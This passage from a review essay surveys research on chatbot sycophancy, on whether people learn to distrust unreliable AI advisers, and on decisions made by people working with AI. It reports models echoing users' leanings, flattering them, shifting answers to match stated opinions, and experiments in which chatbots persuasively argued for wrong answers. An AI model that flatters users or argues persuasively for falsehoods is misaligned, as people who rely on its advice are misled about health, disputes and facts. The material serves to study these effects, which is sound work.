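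The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In messages participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

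People rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more, and in the live conversations were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary chatbot, because the non-sycophantic chatbot was so unfriendly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the live conversations the researchers told this chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, and it is not surprising that they preferred the sycophantic one. Nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations, so being more willing to apologise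 wasn't necessarily better judgement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. It found that a sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time. This harm is different from a wrong belief, but it could help wrong beliefs last if people who find others tiresome stop asking them for second opinions.

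Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on a classic puzzle with a known answer. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then supplied further examples. When these came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the researchers told the chatbot to choose examples that fit each person's guess, 8.4% did. When it behaved as it normally would, only 5.9% did, and people's confidence rose about as much as when it was told to fit their guesses.

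This shows how much worse people did at the puzzle with agreeable examples than with random ones, but not that they did worse with the chatbot than they would have alone. When psychologists first used such puzzles in 1960, people working without a computer also tended to test only examples that fitted their guess. The chatbot may have added little to a mistake that people make anyway.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group with no chatbot, and their results are much more favourable to AI. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes. The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's leaning. If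 users had taken these considerations at face value, people who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that they would.

Instead, the chatbots narrowed the gap by about a fifth. They also made people slightly more accurate on questions with correct answers. The likely reason is that even a one-sided conversation contains useful facts and some counterarguments. When the researchers told the chatbots to be even more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap barely narrowed. People were therefore worse off with a more sycophantic chatbot than with a less sycophantic one, but no worse off than with no chatbot.

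Participants also found the chatbots with extra flattery slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. This is compatible with the finding that people prefer sycophantic advice, because Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with a gushing one. People may like agreement only up to a point. If so, competition for users would keep chatbots fairly agreeable without making them ever more so.

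Batista and Griffiths report that, in a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, short conversations with sycophantic AI made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and made them think more highly of their own intelligence. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the effects came from models that researchers had told to be sycophantic, and that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that study.

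### How sycophantic current models are

Measurements from 2026 differ on how common sycophancy is, mainly because they measure different things. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised, on average, more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Models have become far more capable since 2024, but their sycophancy on this measure showed no clear trend.

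*Pander Score* (2026) instead measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the opinion the user's message implies. Among leading models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Every model became much more likely to go along with doubtful claims when the message was an instruction instead of conversation. These results are compatible with the survey of 102 models, because a chatbot can keep its verdict and still spend most of its answer on the points in the user's favour.

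An average score also doesn't show which cases sycophancy happens in. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave models the same cases repeatedly to find the cases they were undecided about. When a user then gave a fairly confident opinion, it moved the models about 40 percentage points more on the undecided cases than on those they had answered consistently. Some of this is reasonable, since an adviser with no firm view should pay more attention to other people's. But a user who is also unsure gets her own guess back when she most needs an independent opinion. The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5 did not move even on undecided cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points on cases it had answered consistently.

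Small changes in a test can alter these scores. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work showing that scores depend on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. It also warns that most studies use another AI to decide what counts as sycophantic, without checking that people would agree. Rankings of models are therefore less certain than the broad finding that some are much more sycophantic than others.

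### What reduces sycophancy

The differences between models suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy a good deal. When a question has a checkable answer, they can reward the correct answer, as Wen and colleagues did. For other questions, *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends choosing better data at every stage of training, because correcting only the preference stage would come too late. The choice of ratings still matters. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in 2025 and partly blamed the problem on relying too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

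*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a training method that does not require known correct answers. It treats several answers from the same model as if they came from different people, each of whom either reports an honest view or repeats the user's. It aims to reward the honest answers. This could make the model's agreement more informative, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the model makes regardless of what the user thinks.

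Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also go too far, since a chatbot that never changed its answer would be useless to someone who had spotted a real error. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models use partly overlapping internal components to give in to users and to learn from their corrections, so suppressing one behavior may damage the other. It also found no consistent sign that a single mechanism causes models to accept false claims, overpraise people's work and endorse their moral views, so a developer who fixes one of these problems may still have the others.

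Users can reduce sycophancy by asking for advice before revealing what they think. The woman with asthma could describe her symptoms without adding that she would rather stay in bed. That gives the chatbot less to agree with, though it won't help if her description is slanted.

### People flatter too

A defender of the dilemma can reply that none of this is new. Chandra and colleagues mention King Lear and the yes-men who surround powerful people. The incentive that Cheng and Reshidi describe would also apply to a human consultant whose clients check only the advice that surprises them. Flattery from a person also seems to work just as well. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery affected both groups' judgement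 equally.

A single flattering reply from a chatbot is therefore no more dangerous than one from a friend. Whether chatbots are worse overall depends partly on how often each flatters. Models endorsed users 49% more often than newspaper columnists and strangers on Reddit did, but those people have little reason to be kind. Friends who have heard only one side of a quarrel may well be as supportive as a chatbot, but none of these experiments tested that.

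But friends differ. If the woman with asthma asks her sister and a colleague, one of them may disagree with her, and she will learn that the question is less clear than she thought. A sycophantic chatbot can agree with her and then, if she changes her mind, agree with the opposite view. She also knows that her sister loves her and hates arguments, so she can give her sister's agreement less weight. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment that varied the supposed author, those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly influenced.

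If users learn to discount flattery, much of the problem disappears. In the example with two chatbots, the woman is wrong on 73% of the nights when the sycophantic one disagrees with her, compared with 61% of the nights when the ordinary one does. Someone who knew this would ignore the sycophantic chatbot's praise and take its objections seriously. Conlon and Schwardmann found hints that people do something similar: conversations with AI narrowed the gap more among those who used it at least weekly. But to discount flattery by the right amount, the woman has to know how often her chatbot flatters her on this kind of question, and its agreement feels the same whether she is right or wrong.

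## Whether people learn to distrust an unreliable AI

To discount a chatbot's advice by the right amount, a person has to know how often it is wrong. A defender of the dilemma might reply that people notice a bad adviser and stop listening, so no AI can stay both persuasive and unreliable for long. That would require people to discover the chatbot's mistakes and then trust it less on questions where they don't yet know the answer.

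### What older research on advice predicts

Psychologists usually study advice with judge-adviser experiments. One person, the judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and decides whether to revise. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is 0 if the judge ignores the adviser, 0.5 if the judge moves halfway to the adviser's number, and 1 if the judge adopts it.

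According to *Seeking advice*, the most consistent finding is that people give other people's estimates too little weight, although averaging those estimates with their own usually works best. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. These findings are roughly what the defender needs, since they describe people who start out sceptical and soon drop a bad adviser.

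It is less clear that people treat machines this way. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes two opposite tendencies that appear in different contexts. In *algorithm aversion*, which Woods documented, people distrust more accurate machines. In *algorithm appreciation*, people follow advice more readily from an algorithm than they follow identical advice from a person. Most of this research used algorithms that supplied a number or a short recommendation and, unlike a chatbot, could not answer objections.

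*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that people can judge an adviser without knowing the right answers, by checking whether it agrees with them on the things they are surest of. This is sensible if their confident beliefs are usually right, but it fails with a sycophant. In the earlier example of two chatbots that were each right on 70 nights out of 100, the ordinary one agreed with the woman with asthma on 54 nights and the sycophantic one on 78. If she judged them by agreement, she would trust the sycophantic one more.

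### Five conversations with the same chatbot

The most direct test of the defender's reply is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which reports four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, with hypotheses registered in advance. People answered 30 two-option puzzles, half of them about physics. One puzzle asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test got this right. Overall, people were right about half the time.

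They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four puzzles, it was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the person, so the share of people who switched answers directly measures how often people took its advice.

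People saw the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. In both, the fifth puzzle was one they felt unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to see the correct answers or not, and its fifth puzzle was one they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the chatbot had to talk them out of a right answer.

| Uptake on the fifth puzzle | Chatbot right on all four earlier puzzles | Right on two | Right on none |
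|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback (Experiment 3) | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that people had learned to avoid the chatbot that was always wrong.

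With feedback, people did learn, as the defender would predict. Worryingly, though, 67% of people in the third row gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of, because the chatbot had been right four times before. Only 38% did so without feedback on its record. So feedback protected people from a chatbot that was always wrong, but made them more vulnerable to the first mistake of one that had always been right. Current chatbots are much more like the second kind. Someone who has seen a chatbot give good advice about several other symptoms has better reason to believe it about asthma, and may be worse off for believing it.

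In Experiment 1, 61% of people followed a chatbot they had just seen fail four times out of four, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Their choice may have been partly reasonable, even though it seems foolish, because it can take many visible mistakes to undo an AI's strong reputation. Suppose someone had previously asked chatbots ten questions and received nine correct answers. Four mistakes in a row would bring that record to nine out of 14, or 64%, which is still better than the 49% that people scored on these puzzles alone.

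Experiment 3 also gave some participants only a one-line hint naming the AI's answer, to test whether people were responding to the conversation or just to the chatbot's record. Hints changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations. When people received feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too (25% against 6%), so people didn't need a conversation to learn whether to trust the AI. Conversation mainly made the AI more persuasive, even when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, that AI misled 16% of people with a hint and 48% with a conversation.

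### Noticing a false argument without distrusting its source

People who received no feedback still resisted bad arguments more often than good ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted several false arguments were no harder to persuade on the fifth puzzle. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

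The advantage of arguing for the truth also depended heavily on how sure people were. Across all four experiments, in conversations where the chatbot's record could not distort the comparison, AI advisers won 81% of disagreements when they were right and 71% when they were wrong. The estimated gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. People mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when correct advisers have the least advantage over wrong ones. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better protected, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

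Some false positions are hard for a chatbot to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to work out when it will be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave in 54% of the time. But in Experiment 4, which left out this puzzle, GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations. If newer models hold a false position more consistently, people will have fewer contradictions to notice.

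Flattery may make the problem worse. Of the tactics that the researchers looked for in the chatbot's opening message, only flattery predicted successful persuasion. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. It also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles.

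Liu and colleagues found more encouraging evidence that people can use what they already know to learn to distrust an unreliable AI. In their quiz, people sometimes stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Before this happened, they ended up choosing Claude's answer 72.6% of the time, and afterwards 60.5%. People who are hard to persuade are more likely to have this experience, which could explain some of the drop. But there was no similar drop with human persuaders, so people probably did learn something about Claude.

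The two results may differ because people's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in the quiz. People working alone got about 70% of its questions right. In the puzzle experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers also chose the puzzles for discussion so that each person had been right on about half of them, and had the chatbot agree with the person on half of the first four, so people could not use the method that Pescetelli and Yeung describe. The experiments therefore show only that people fail to learn when they have neither feedback nor reliable knowledge of their own. A nurse who uses a chatbot for medical questions would probably notice its mistakes much sooner than most of her patients.

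Other features of the puzzle experiments probably made people easier to persuade than they would be elsewhere. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for right answers. Conversations in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average. The chatbot also argued for an assigned side, as in the persuasion experiments, and was allowed to lie, so its mistakes may not be typical. But a chatbot that is wrong every time should be unusually easy to catch.

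### AI and human advisers with the same record

Experiment 4 is directly relevant to the claim that a fallible AI is no worse than a fallible person. The researchers recruited American adults online and gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, without telling them which. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record, people adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

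The researchers made the two kinds of adviser equally accurate by assigning their answers. Each was right on all or half of the first four puzzles, and on about half of the final ones. The final puzzle therefore allows a fair comparison, in which each group started with about 50% of its answers right and the adviser always disagreed:

| Adviser | Uptake of right advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Accuracy after the advice |
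|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | About 58% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | About 66% |

The last column comes from the formula for assisted accuracy. On these figures, equally accurate advice helped people about half as much when it came from the AI, because they believed many more of its mistakes. The eight-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the AI's greater overall persuasiveness could not. If people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates from more accurate advisers, the AI would become the better choice once advisers were right in more than about 70% of disagreements. On many subjects, today's chatbots are probably right more often than that when they disagree with an ordinary person.

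The AI and the human advisers gave equally accurate recommendations, but the humans' explanations were less accurate. When arguing for a right answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Many of the human advisers didn't understand the puzzles, and half the time they were arguing against their own answer. So people had some reason to find the AI more convincing when it was right, but this doesn't explain why it was also so convincing when it was wrong.

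This may be partly because people lie badly. Human advisers succeeded only 26% of the time when they argued for a wrong answer they had originally rejected, but 43% of the time when they argued for a wrong answer they had chosen themselves. The second case, an honest mistake, is the fairer comparison for everyday advice, and people were still less persuasive there than the AI, which succeeded 63% of the time.

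More trust in an AI doesn't always mean more influence over what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT or another participant, neither of which was told to take a side. People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the other participant, but average donations were similar: £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice.

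One reason may be that the AI and human advisers gave such similar advice. When they suggested a sum, it averaged about £36 for both. The AI also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, so it often gave people no reason to change their plan. The experiment is a good reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of whether people follow advice, but it can't show what happens when a trusted AI disagrees with someone about a fact.

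### When extra trust in AI makes people more accurate

People often give each other's advice too little weight, so relying more on an AI can correct a mistake instead of causing one. Fu and Hanaki (2024) tested this in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* with 87 students at the University of Osaka. The students read 30 news articles, some of them partly or wholly written by an old AI model, and estimated what percentage of each article a person had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

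GPT-4 and the students were almost equally accurate, at 72.1% and 71.9%, where 100% would mean every estimate was perfect. But the average weight of advice was 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for fellow students. Students who saw GPT-4's estimates improved their accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4%, while those who saw other students' estimates improved from 71.3% to 72.7%.

Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger improvement mainly to GPT-4's better advice. That seems doubtful, because the average difference in quality was so small. A simpler explanation is that the students who saw GPT-4's advice came closer to averaging it with their own estimates. Combining two equally good estimates with independent errors works best when each gets half the weight, and 0.59 is closer to half than 0.33 is. Averaging only helps with numerical questions. The two answers to the canoe puzzle, for example, can't be averaged.

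Because people relied more on GPT-4 than on a student, its advice was again more likely to improve an estimate when the advice was good and less likely to when the advice was poor. People gave somewhat more weight to better advice, so they had some sense of its quality. But over the 30 rounds, during which they never saw the right answers, they showed no sign of learning how much to rely on advice overall.

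People also misplace their trust in human experts. In further sessions in 2025, students gave more weight to linguistics experts (0.55) than to ChatGPT (0.51), although the experts' estimates were slightly less accurate. The students didn't know that the experts had no financial incentive to be accurate. They appear to have trusted the title of expert, much as other people may trust a fluent chatbot.

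### How soon people find out the truth

The defender's reply is therefore strongest where people quickly learn whether the advice was right. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites earlier research in which obvious errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it. But many of a chatbot's errors are not obvious, and how soon people discover them varies greatly across everyday questions.

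| When people learn the truth | Examples | What experience can teach them |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | Directions, a spreadsheet formula, the name of a song | A good deal, if the mistake is visible |
| Within days or weeks | Reviving a houseplant, fixing a leaking tap, returning a purchase | Something, if they remember what the chatbot advised |
| After months or years | Investments, diets, career choices | Little, because luck and many other causes affect the result |
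| After some mistakes but not others | Whether a symptom needs urgent care | A biased picture of the chatbot's accuracy |
| Rarely or never | Historical disputes, private quarrels, political questions | Almost nothing |

People learn slowly from rare feedback, even when it is reliable. Suppose someone asks a chatbot one medical question a month and eventually learns the right answer to a quarter of them, or three a year. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that it will be right on all three. If it is right 95% of the time, the chance is 86%. A year without a visible mistake is therefore weak evidence that she has the more accurate chatbot.

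Biased feedback can be worse than none. If a chatbot sends the woman with asthma to hospital unnecessarily, a doctor will probably tell her so that night. If it wrongly tells her to wait, she may get through the night by luck and never find out. Suppose it makes 20 mistakes of each kind, and she discovers all the needless trips but only four of the missed emergencies. She would reasonably conclude that the chatbot is too cautious. The next time it told her to go in, she might stay home.

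## Decisions made with AI compared with either party alone

People who are slow to notice an AI's mistakes can still make better decisions with it than without it if it is right often enough. To test this, researchers give the same task to people working alone, to an AI working alone, and to people who see the AI's answer before they decide. *Augmentation* means that people do better with the AI than without it, and *synergy* means that they also do better than the AI alone.

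### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices, it converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). Average augmentation, the gain over people working alone, was 0.64, which is fairly large. Average synergy, the gain over whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, was −0.23, a small loss.

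To measure synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combined group only with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. At one point the paper describes the groups as having "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", which can be misread as saying they did worse than both. A group without synergy can still be more accurate than the human alone. If someone is right 60% of the time alone, an AI is right 80% of the time, and the person using the AI is right 75% of the time, she is 5 points less accurate than the AI but 15 points more accurate than she is without it.

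In one of the experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. The formula for assisted accuracy gives about 69% for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong but follows nearly four-fifths of it.

The same researchers also used an equally accurate AI to help people identify birds. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI, which was better than either did alone. To reach 90%, people had to be good at telling right advice from wrong. If they and the AI made their mistakes independently, they would have had to accept something like 80% of the right advice and only 10% of the wrong advice.

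Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits the wider pattern, in which the combination beat both by 0.46 on average when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

The positive figure supports the dilemma's defender more than the headline result suggests. When people are more accurate than the AI, outperforming the better party means outperforming people without AI. So even AI systems that were less accurate than their users tended to make those users more accurate. The earlier example, in which an adviser who is right 75% of the time makes someone who is right 80% of the time less accurate, assumed that she couldn't tell good advice from bad. In these experiments, people often could, at least partly.

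There are two reasons for caution. The figure of 0.64 is probably too high, because statistical tests suggested that journals were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped people. And most of the systems were older kinds of AI that classified or predicted things, so they had little chance to persuade anyone to make a mistake.

Average synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the positive figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. In a choice between options, the person and the AI each produce a complete answer, and if the answers differ, only one can be used. When they create something together, each can do the parts they are better at.

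### Feedback, and newer studies of language models

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no overall difference, but a reanalysis of the same 74 papers suggests that this average combines two opposite effects. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical experiment gave people about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that were told the correct answers as they went along.

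| Average synergy | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero, and the +0.30 comes from only 24 results. The gap between the two figures is still fairly convincing, because the estimated probability that feedback is associated with higher synergy when the AI explains itself is 97%. One plausible reading is that an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. That would match the puzzle experiments described earlier, in which the chatbot's record affected people only if they saw the correct answers.

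But none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Even if feedback is the cause, people rarely get it outside the laboratory for many of the questions they ask chatbots.

The original meta-analysis covered studies only up to the point when chatbots were becoming common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who also wrote the original, have since published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 edition covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Average synergy was −0.35, but only 171 of the results included a score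 for the AI alone.

The lower synergy figure doesn't mean that people have become worse at using AI. If an AI improves from 80% to 95% accuracy and its users improve from 75% to 85%, the users fall further behind the AI even though they make fewer mistakes. The two meta-analyses also mix measures of accuracy with measures of speed and quality, so their figures don't directly measure how often people are right.

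Similarly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that doctors working with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

On average, then, the evidence favours using AI over going without. But averages can't settle whether to rely on it, because the case the dilemma omits may be confined to particular questions. A disappointing result for people with AI also needn't mean that the AI was too persuasive. That would explain people following wrong advice, but not ignoring right advice or leaving out information the AI needs.

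### Following wrong advice

The largest effects come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, next to ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy on the last 40 |
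|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions. The suggestions were right for 70% of those 40 mammograms, so the less experienced radiologists would have done better by copying every one. Because all the radiologists saw suggestions, the figures don't show whether they did worse than they would have unaided. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a real product.

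Training people to use AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. The journal digest NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those whose advice contained planted serious errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. This trial also compared two kinds of advice, so it can't show whether the faulty advice made doctors less accurate than they would have been unaided.

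*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment in which wrong AI recommendations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline. Right recommendations reportedly made a correct decision ten times as likely, but this must refer to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. *AI Consilium* summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining its decisions did not prevent this.

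These falls are less damning than they sound, because they have to be weighed against the gains from correct advice. When the AI is wrong and a person either keeps her own answer or takes the AI's, the advice cannot improve her answer and may make it worse. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice from an AI and could not reply. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. But in the original analysis, the same people beat both unaided people and the AI overall, because the AI was right often enough to make up for those losses.

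AI assistance can barely change people's average accuracy and still make them much less accurate on one kind of question. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of human raters answered 62.5% of questions correctly without help, 61.7% with one form of AI assistance, and 64.5% with another. But the first form lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, while both forms raised it by more than 30 points on another set.

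With assistance, the raters' mistakes also became more like the AI's. On questions a comparison model got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with one form of assistance and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the other. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively. The researchers did not treat these comparisons as proof of causation. The assistants also couldn't search the web, which may explain the poor result on factual questions. Still, someone who relied on the overall score would have had no warning of that poor result.

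### How uncertain advice misled radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI can do harm even when it admits it is unsure, although in principle people could then fall back on their own judgement. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

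The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average because two effects cancelled out. Seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure. Seeing the estimate also made radiologists less accurate when they were already confident that a condition was absent.

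Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight overall, and they treated those estimates as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is harmless, and puts the chance of disease at 5%. The AI then reports 40%, mainly because of the same shadow. She has already considered the shadow, but she treats the AI's estimate as new evidence and orders a follow-up that the patient doesn't need.

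This is the double counting that Kong and colleagues model. It is persuasion only in a weak sense, because the AI made no argument and expressed no confidence, but people still shifted too far in response to its number in some cases.

Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. But even an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have been only slightly better than the AI alone. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI assigned a higher probability to the one with the condition 85% of the time, and the ideal combination would have done so 88% of the time.

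Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend sending most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. The image classifier they used dates from 2019, so radiologists might have less to add to a current system. But a better classifier would not necessarily change how radiologists respond to its uncertainty.

### Ignoring right advice

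In several studies of doctors, the AI was not persuasive enough. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with GPT-4 were therefore no worse than unaided doctors, but much worse than GPT-4 alone.

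*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found much the same with a newer model, GPT-5.4. Doctors' answers improved modestly with its help but still scored below those of the best models working alone. The conversations show that doctors often left out appropriate recommendations from the AI, which is one reason for the gap. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual answers and the AI's advice in those conversations. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average.

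In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists diagnosing rare diseases corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestions, and only occasionally changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

These results count against the simple claim that people believe AI too readily. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial would have scored higher if the AI had been more persuasive, since even accepting all its answers would have given them the model's own higher score. A defender of the dilemma could reasonably say that, for experts with good AI tools, trusting the AI too little is currently a worse fault than trusting it too much.

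However, the studies measure how doctors responded to advice that was mostly good, so they don't show that the same doctors would resist the occasional bad recommendation. The trial with planted errors suggests that they sometimes wouldn't. People can reject good advice on some questions and accept bad advice on others, and an AI that became more persuasive across the board would reduce the first error but increase the second.

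### Losing information in conversation

The clearest case of people with AI doing worse than both alternatives comes from the study of the public by Bean and colleagues, discussed earlier. Chatbot users named a medical condition that could explain the symptoms about a third of the time, compared with a little under half the time for the control group and 94.9% of the time for the chatbots alone.

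On the other task, choosing the right level of care, chatbot users did worse than the chatbots alone but no worse than people without a chatbot. For Llama 3, one of the three chatbots, the gap between users and the chatbot alone could have been due to chance.

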